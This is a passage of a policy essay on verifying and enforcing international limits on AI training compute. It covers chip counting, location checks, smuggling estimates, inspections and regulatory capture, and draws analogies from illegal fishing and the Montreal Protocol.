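A model can also learn from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation is one reason catching up takes less computing power than leading. A limit that stopped everyone from training stronger models would also prevent stronger teachers, but developers could still use existing models as teachers.

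Developers may also spread training over many sites. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Governments could respond by lowering the number of chips or amount of memory that anyone may keep unmonitored, but this would make monitoring more intrusive.

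None of these measures helps much once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. The largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte, and a state that deleted every copy of such a model might be unable to prove it to its rivals.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips, and Barnett thinks tracking new production would be considerably easier than tracing chips already sold. A factory count would show how many chips exist and who first received them, but not what the owners do with them. A worldwide register of chips is still a proposal, though Ansari considers it an engineering problem that needs no fundamental research.

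For now, the public figures come from company accounts and customs records. Nvidia doesn't consistently report its sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, prices and remarks to investors. Epoch AI also estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, and that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Such figures can be used to judge the size of the world's stock, but not to tell whether a few thousand chips are missing.

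Governments can already use satellite and infrared images, news reports and suppliers' public statements to find large data centres. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the images and news reports would be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Power use and heat can reveal a large cluster, but not whether its chips are training a language model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often detection based on power use raises false alarms.

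Timing a chip's replies can also reveal where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own. They estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only on installed and connected chips, so it cannot locate those in transit or in storage.

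The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced AI chips exported from the United States. A House committee approved it in March 2026. In July, several sources said an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill would include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls provide the best evidence of how many chips evade restrictions. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, roughly a third of China's. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, which supports the low end of the range. The rest is an allowance for undetected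 smuggling.

Trade records suggest that some restricted chips reach China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

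Prosecutors have brought several cases. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that an indictment unsealed on 8 December alleges that a Chinese executive working on behalf of Megaspeed conspired to divert servers to China. Megaspeed is the company that members of Congress had asked Nvidia about.

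A leak of 3 per cent might be tolerable under a cap on the world's total compute, but it is much more serious for a limit on single training runs. One per cent of 660,000 chips, working together at 10^15 useful operations a second each, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days. However, these chips went to a country that wanted them and had not agreed to give them up. If China joined an agreement because it wanted the limit to hold, its own officials would have a reason to look for smuggled chips.

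### Records, inspections and informants

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes. Ansari reports that software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy on cooperative systems. Inspectors would still have many false alarms to sort through. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it flags 19 training runs and 49 other jobs.

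Records kept on a chip could show how much computing it has done, even outside the cloud. The H100 has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and their readings would not satisfy a suspicious rival. Tamper-resistant meters exist only as designs, one of which would use thousands of small security circuits that take up less than 1 per cent of the chip's area. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of 300 to 4,000 over those five and a half to eight years, so much smaller clusters would be enough to reach that ability by the time the meters were widespread.

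Inspectors, by contrast, could start now. They would compare serial numbers in a data centre with a list of the chips that should be there, which is another reason to have a register. They could check just a sample. If a tenth of the chips at a large site were missing, a random sample of 30 from the list would reveal at least one gap 96 per cent of the time. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a cheaper check, not yet used for chips, in which owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send in a few chips chosen at random. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so they could do this without much disruption.

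Inspections take a lot of staff, and the American export agency has a small budget and outdated technology. Inspectors who go only where a government sends them can also miss what it hasn't declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s because it relied heavily on routine checks of particular facilities. It later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

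People who build and run data centres may know about sites that are not on any list. Scher and colleagues mention researchers, hardware sellers and air-conditioning technicians, and recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes. They think international inspectors would benefit most, because inspectors have no other way to get this information.

In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme against chip smuggling, but the House still had to approve it, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). An international programme has only been proposed, and inspectors could never take a lack of reports as proof that a country was hiding nothing.

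### What inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman's problem, that checks strict enough to prevent cheating may reveal too much to be safe, applies strongly to data centres. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The same cluster may serve companies, scientists, spies and soldiers. To confirm the size of one run, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, their connections, their network traffic and the work itself. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

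Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can find a forbidden run in a stream of reports can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival can also store the reports and analyze them later with better software. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to share less, which makes its rival less certain, so the rival demands more access and the fear grows.

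How much access is enough depends partly on technology and partly on a political judgement about how much doubt a government can accept. For example, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

The technical proposals try to prove compliance without revealing anything else. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* describes research on "information barriers", which remove secret design details from measurements of a warhead, and on ways to confirm that two objects match without revealing what they look like. The inspected state also needs to know what the equipment can collect, or it will suspect that the equipment collects more than proof of compliance.

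For AI, the closest equivalent is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a developer carried out each step of training on the declared data, but producing them takes a lot of computation. A kind that takes less computation shows only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on an auditor's examples. It wouldn't show how much compute the training used, which is what a limit depends on.

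*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a cluster, without using any processor that both sides have to trust. The record would help show that no undeclared work took place, but somebody would still have to judge whether the declared work was legal. Another idea is to check training records on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

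Daley considers it unproven that any such system could keep secrets from a determined state, and wants American and Chinese specialists to test candidate systems together before their governments settle on positions. Scientists did this for the detection of nuclear tests, but it took two decades. At one halving every eight months, there would be thirty halvings in that time.

Barnett suggests that if states did not trust any monitoring system enough, they could, as a last resort, disconnect their AI chips and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power. Inspectors would learn little about the work the chips used to do, but the owners would lose all the income and services the chips provide.

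## Who could enforce such limits, and what would stop the enforcer from being captured?

Inspectors can report a violation, but somebody else has to punish it, and when the violator is a country, there may be nobody strong enough to do so. Countries with nobody above them compete much as firms do. A tax on ruthlessness stops selection inside the country that imposes it, but it also slows that country's growth. Selection between countries continues, so the restrained ones lose influence, disappear or drop the policy. Bostrom therefore thought that such a tax could last only under a singleton, which has no rivals and can keep the tax indefinitely.

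Suppose two countries start out equal, and the tax limits the first country's growth to 4 per cent a year while the second grows at 5 per cent. The first country will have 28 per cent of their combined economy after a century and 13 per cent after two.

### Must the restrained country lose?

How fast the restrained country's share falls depends on the size of the loss from restraint and whether that loss compounds. If the tax lowers growth by a tenth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, the country still has a 47.6 per cent share after a century and takes about 2,300 years to fall to 10 per cent. If the tax takes 5 per cent of output every year but leaves the growth rate alone, the share drops to 49 per cent and stays there.

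Countries do keep some disadvantageous policies for a long time. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. But Assadi doubts that we can infer much about the distant future from such cases. Technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the practices that suit any one stage of it. If technological progress ever stops, selection will have enough time to do so. Bostrom adds that people copied into computers could double their numbers in days, so selection could then act quickly.

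A country that is easy to defend can ignore a richer neighbour. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the continents, but the Andaman islanders kept their way of life because nobody could reach them. Defence protects only what a country already holds. Bostrom points out that restrained agents could keep all their property and still end up with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because their rivals would take everything that had no owner. Defence also fails if a small group can destroy everything, a possibility one commenter raised in reply to Carlsmith's talk.

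Restrained countries can also refuse to trade with ruthless ones. If ruthlessness adds 1 percentage point to a country's growth and trade with its restrained neighbours adds 1.5, a ruthless country that loses this trade grows more slowly than it would have with restraint. The threat works only if the neighbours buy enough of the country's exports and are willing to lose the trade themselves.

### Ships that choose their own lawmaker

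A fishing ship on the high seas answers mainly to the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose that country. A "flag of convenience" belongs to a country that registers foreigners' ships and usually demands less of them. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (Le Billon, Ladefoged and Sumaila, 2026) lists lower taxes, insurance fees, safety costs and labour costs among the attractions. A ship may also escape a regional catch limit if its flag state never joined the body that sets it. Flag states are in the same position as Bostrom's countries, because one that enforces strict rules can lose ships to one that does not.

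*Tracking elusive and shifting identities of the global fishing fleet* combined registry records for about 35,000 vessels with a decade of satellite positions and found that about 17 per cent of high-seas fishing was by vessels that were potentially unauthorised or outside international regulation. Global Fishing Watch's *Research Helps Unmask Shifting Vessel Identities in the Global Fishing Fleet* reports that 116 states were involved in changes of flag, though 20 of them accounted for about 80 per cent of cases. Many of these flag changes are legitimate.

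*Tax havens and global environmental degradation* (Galaz, Crona and colleagues, 2018) reports that tax havens flagged only 4 per cent of registered fishing vessels, but had at some time flagged 70 per cent of the vessels known for illegal, unreported or unregulated fishing. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the 4 per cent counts only current flags and the 70 per cent includes past ones. Some ships don't register at all. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports 587 ships with false flags, though this count covers shipping in general.

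The best record of how ship owners respond to enforcement comes from the Southern Ocean. In the mid-1990s, illegal catches of toothfish, a valuable deep-water species, were several times larger than legal ones. The countries that manage the fishery through a commission called CCAMLR began to strike offending ships off their registers and put pressure on other flag states. *Adapting to Regional Enforcement* (Österblom, Sumaila and colleagues, 2010) traces what the owners did next.

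| Period | Records of suspected illegal activity | Leading flags, as a share of records with a known flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 39 | Argentina 24%, Belize 21%, Chile 16% |
| 2000–2004 | 41 | Uruguay 23%, Russia 13% |
| 2005–2009 | 67 | Togo 38%, Equatorial Guinea 23% |

Argentina, Chile, Uruguay and Russia belonged to the commission. Togo and Equatorial Guinea did not, and both scored very low on government effectiveness and control of corruption. They scored better on political stability, so owners may have been looking for governments too weak to punish them but unlikely to collapse.

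So far this is what Bostrom's argument predicts, but the estimated illegal catch fell substantially over the same years, even though the number of records rose because patrols were looking harder. Coastal states drove the ships out of their own waters. Port Louis in Mauritius and Walvis Bay in Namibia, which together accounted for about nine-tenths of the recorded landings in the first period, eventually stopped receiving recorded illegal catches. Countries with a stake in the fishery did this without a world authority, although Österblom and colleagues could not tell whether the missing ships had stopped fishing illegally or moved to other oceans.

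### Ports, markets and subsidies

Governments have since tried to do the same worldwide. The Port State Measures Agreement, which has 84 parties, requires them to keep foreign vessels implicated in illegal fishing from using their ports. Some owners evade this by moving the catch to a refrigerated cargo ship at sea. According to Le Billon and colleagues, suspect vessels are more likely to visit a strict port after they have met such a ship, presumably because they no longer carry the evidence. Others sail to a port without checks, which at least takes extra fuel and time.

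Importers can apply pressure too. The European Union gives a "yellow card" to countries that fail to control their fleets, and a "red card" bans their fish. The world's unreported catch has fallen since the mid-1990s, and such trade measures may have contributed. But the figures would also fall if owners had become better at passing off illegal fish as legal. The EU has also given most of its cards to developing countries, while large companies are better equipped to satisfy or deceive the inspectors.

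The World Trade Organization's agreement on fishing subsidies restricts some of the government money that keeps the fleets at sea. It prohibits subsidies for illegal fishing, for unregulated fishing on the high seas, and for fishing overfished stocks unless the government is helping them to recover, according to WRI's *WTO Agreement to Tackle Harmful Fisheries Enters into Force* (2025). It took effect on 15 September 2025, once two-thirds of the members had ratified it. The United Nations target behind it had a 2020 deadline, according to IISD, a research institute. Le Billon and colleagues call its implementation uncertain, and it has been in force for little more than a year, which is too short to see an effect on fish.

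Breaking the rules is still profitable. Sumaila and two co-authors calculated in 2006 that even if authorities detected a fifth of offences, fines would have to be 24 times higher to make illegal fishing unprofitable. An owner who is caught can also rename the ship and change its flag. A permanent number on the hull would let authorities identify the ship anyway, but Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF complained in their *Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026) that the Atlantic tuna commission still didn't require one for every eligible vessel over 12 metres.

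### A treaty that made staying out expensive

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had better results. It limited CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its fourth article restricted trade with countries that refused to join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from those countries in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing goods that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out was exempt if it could show that it obeyed the limits.

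A penalty like this grows with the membership. Suppose staying out saves a country 6, and each member that stops trading with it costs it 0.2. The country stays out when there are 20 members, because it loses only 4, but joins when there are 40, because it would otherwise lose 8. Past 30 members, every country in this position wants to join, and each one that does adds to the pressure on the rest. The economist Scott Barrett credited much of the treaty's success to the trade rules for this reason.

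By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99 per cent. The treaty's trade rules were one reason. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch and gave them ten extra years to do it, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Universal membership did not prevent cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Anyone with the right instruments could detect the gas in the air, and the Chinese government had reasons to act against its own factories.

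Trade penalties suit CFCs better than fish, because a few large companies made most CFCs, whereas a fish looks the same whoever caught it. AI chips are like CFCs, since outsiders depend on a handful of suppliers. Finished AI models are not, because anyone with a copy can make another.

### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi asks more generally what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. This has happened before, when early farmers took over the land from hunter-gatherers because there were more of them, even though they were sicker and worse fed. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence could stop it from happening again, and any one of these might be enough.

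The probability of an evolutionary future is then at least the probability that world government, strong coordination and a defensive advantage are all missing. As an illustration, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of no world government, a 50 per cent chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50 per cent chance of no defensive advantage if both are missing. That would make the probability of an evolutionary future at least 15 per cent. Assadi argues that anyone who wants to dismiss the possibility has to be very confident about at least one of the three conditions.

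Coordination without a government usually fails because a country may sign an agreement and then cheat. Assadi suggests extending a proposal by Jon Hovi and others for environmental treaties, in which each country pays a large deposit to a third party and forfeits it if it cheats. If a country would gain 30 by cheating and the others would notice half the time, a deposit of more than 60 makes the expected loss greater than the gain. Countries would still have to agree on who holds the money and who decides whether a country has cheated.

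Machines could also enforce a treaty automatically, but each side would have to trust the code. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard that is. Entrants had to write warhead-checking software that looked trustworthy but was designed to deceive. The winning program could confirm an object as a nuclear warhead even when it held very little nuclear material.

Assadi's strong coordination is closer to Bostrom's singleton than it sounds. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so treaties that covered every dangerous kind of competition, and that nobody could leave, would qualify. The remaining dispute is whether one body should hold the power or several should share it.

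Dividing enforcement among several authorities protects against capture only if a company has to satisfy all of them, and it makes capture easier if the company can choose which one to deal with. Suppose a dishonest fishing company has a one-in-ten chance of corrupting any given authority. If it can try ten flag states and needs only one of them, it has about a 65 per cent chance of success. If its fish must get past the flag state, the port and the importing country, its chance falls to one in a thousand. The real chance is higher, since one forged certificate may fool all three.

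### Buying the rule-maker

Companies try to corrupt authorities. Ghana prohibits foreign ownership of trawlers that fly its flag, yet Le Billon and colleagues report that Chinese companies illegally own many of them through Ghanaian front companies. Ghana loses an estimated $14 million to $24 million a year in licence fees and penalties. Elsewhere, industrial fleets have bribed officials at every level, from ministers to inspectors.

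Regulators can also be captured by subtler means than bribery. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Established firms want governments to subsidize them, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. If a rule costs ten million customers $10 each and brings five firms $20 million each, the firms will hire lobbyists, but no customer will spend a day fighting over $10. Fishing quotas based on past catches fit this pattern, since the boats that had caught the most had the most to gain from that formula.

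Ruthless competitors also have an advantage in fights over the rules. In the contest between the two boat owners, the one with half the costs won two-thirds of the prize. If a lobbyist who is willing to lie or bribe can buy influence at half the price, he should win two-thirds of the fights over rules as well. Each owner also spent two-ninths of what the prize was worth. At that rate, a rule worth $90 million would attract $20 million from each side, and one worth $90 billion would attract $20 billion from each. Control of an enforcer with power over the whole world would be the most valuable prize, so it would attract the most spending.

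Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where rail journeys were too long for trucks to threaten the railways much. Airline regulation also seemed to fit the theory, since the Civil Aeronautics Board did not let a single new company join the major carriers for forty years. But in 1978 Congress abolished most of the controls, although most of the large airlines opposed the change. If the airlines had captured their regulator, they should have been able to keep the controls.

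Research on the "revolving door" between government and industry is similarly mixed. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office, so clients had been paying for the connection. Yet a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had, on average, pursued their cases harder than others. This may be because tough enforcement shows a lawyer's skills to future employers.

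Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people are too quick to conclude that a regulator has been captured. A rule that benefits an industry may also benefit the public, so showing capture requires evidence that the industry pushed the regulator away from the public interest. On this evidence, capture is a common risk that varies in strength, and Stigler's claim that it is the normal purpose of regulation goes too far.

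### Making capture harder

Rotating officials keeps them from forming long relationships with the firms they regulate. In a laboratory game that Klaus Abbink published in 2004, bribery fell significantly when the players acting as officials and firms changed partners every round. Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci similarly found that mayors of Italian towns who stayed for another term attracted fewer bidders for public contracts and gave more of the contracts to the same firms. But a new official knows less and may have to learn the job from the industry.

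Open records let outsiders check on both firms and officials. *How Shining a Light on Ships Could Help Solve Illegal Fishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) describes the Mombasa Declaration, in which sixteen countries committed to transparency as their main means of fighting illegal fishing. Radar images from 2017 to 2021 suggest that only about a quarter of the larger fishing vessels at sea were publicly broadcasting their positions. But openness also lets a lobbyist who has paid for a vote check that the politician delivered it.

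Setting limits by an automatic formula gives officials fewer favours to grant. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found that from 2001 to 2015, European fisheries ministers, who negotiated behind closed doors, set catch limits about 20 per cent above scientific advice on average. A law that tied the limit to the scientists' estimate would have removed the ministers' discretion, but it would also have given industry a reason to lobby the scientists or whoever writes the formula. A formula can also go out of date, as a fixed limit on training compute would within a few years. Legislators could schedule revisions in advance and assign them to a body separate from the enforcer, so that a company would have to win over both.

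### An enforcer that nobody can replace

All these safeguards require somebody outside the enforcer who can read the records, enforce the rotation or leave, but nobody would be outside a world government. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that the subjects and rulers of a global totalitarian state would have no freer country next door where they could see that life could be better. Such a state could also stagnate without falling behind anyone. Hanson suspects that even a well-meaning world government would decay without competition, as old firms and legal systems do. Bostrom concedes that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and says that whether to promote one now is a separate question.

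Carlsmith shares these fears. To keep locust-like agents from winning, an authority might have to limit reproduction, economic growth, new technology and the settlement of space. He compares it to Cronus, the god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. He says people who call for strong control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, but may get one with the vices of guilds and monopolies. He isn't sure such control is possible. Selection acts on people, firms, institutions and ideas at once, and an authority that stopped all of it might also end learning and discovery.

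He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of it, because locusts would refuse any agreement. He has considered whether a world of locusts might be tolerable, since they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, might be conscious, and might make a world as varied as nature is now. But he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, and he is unwilling to take that risk. People may also need similar powers for other reasons, such as stopping anyone who wants to create suffering for its own sake.

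The controls could be narrower than feared. When a listener proposed forbidding only locusts and leaving everyone else alone, Carlsmith agreed that this would make the problem easier if only a small range of values had the dangerous advantage. Bostrom likewise imagines a singleton that permits experiments and intervenes only when one turns out badly.

How much risk of tyranny to accept depends on the alternative. Suppose unlimited competition would leave the future with half its potential value, a good singleton would secure 90 per cent, and a tyrannical one would be worth nothing. A singleton is then the better bet if the chance of tyranny is below 44 per cent. If treaties could secure 75 per cent without that danger, the chance would have to be below 17 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a workable treaty greatly weakens the case for a singleton, and Assadi thinks it may be more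 promising to promote coordination among many powers.
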